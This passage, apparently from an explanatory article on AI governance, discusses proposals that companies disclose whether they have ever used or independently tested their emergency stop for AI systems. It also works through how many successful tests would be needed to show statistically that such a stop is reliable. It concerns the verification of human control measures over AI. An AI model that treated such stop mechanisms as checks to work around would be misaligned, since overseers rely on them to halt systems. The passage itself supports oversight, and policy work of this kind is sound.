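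Rosenbacke and colleagues would have companies report whether they have ever used their stop or tested it in front of independent observers. They would prefer an honest admission that a company has never stopped anything to a description of its procedure. California's idea of continual verification could provide such tests, but a few successes would not prove much. After 12 successful monthly tests, an observer could be 95% confident only that the stop fails less than about 22% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time would take 299 successful tests in a row, or almost 25 years of monthly testing.
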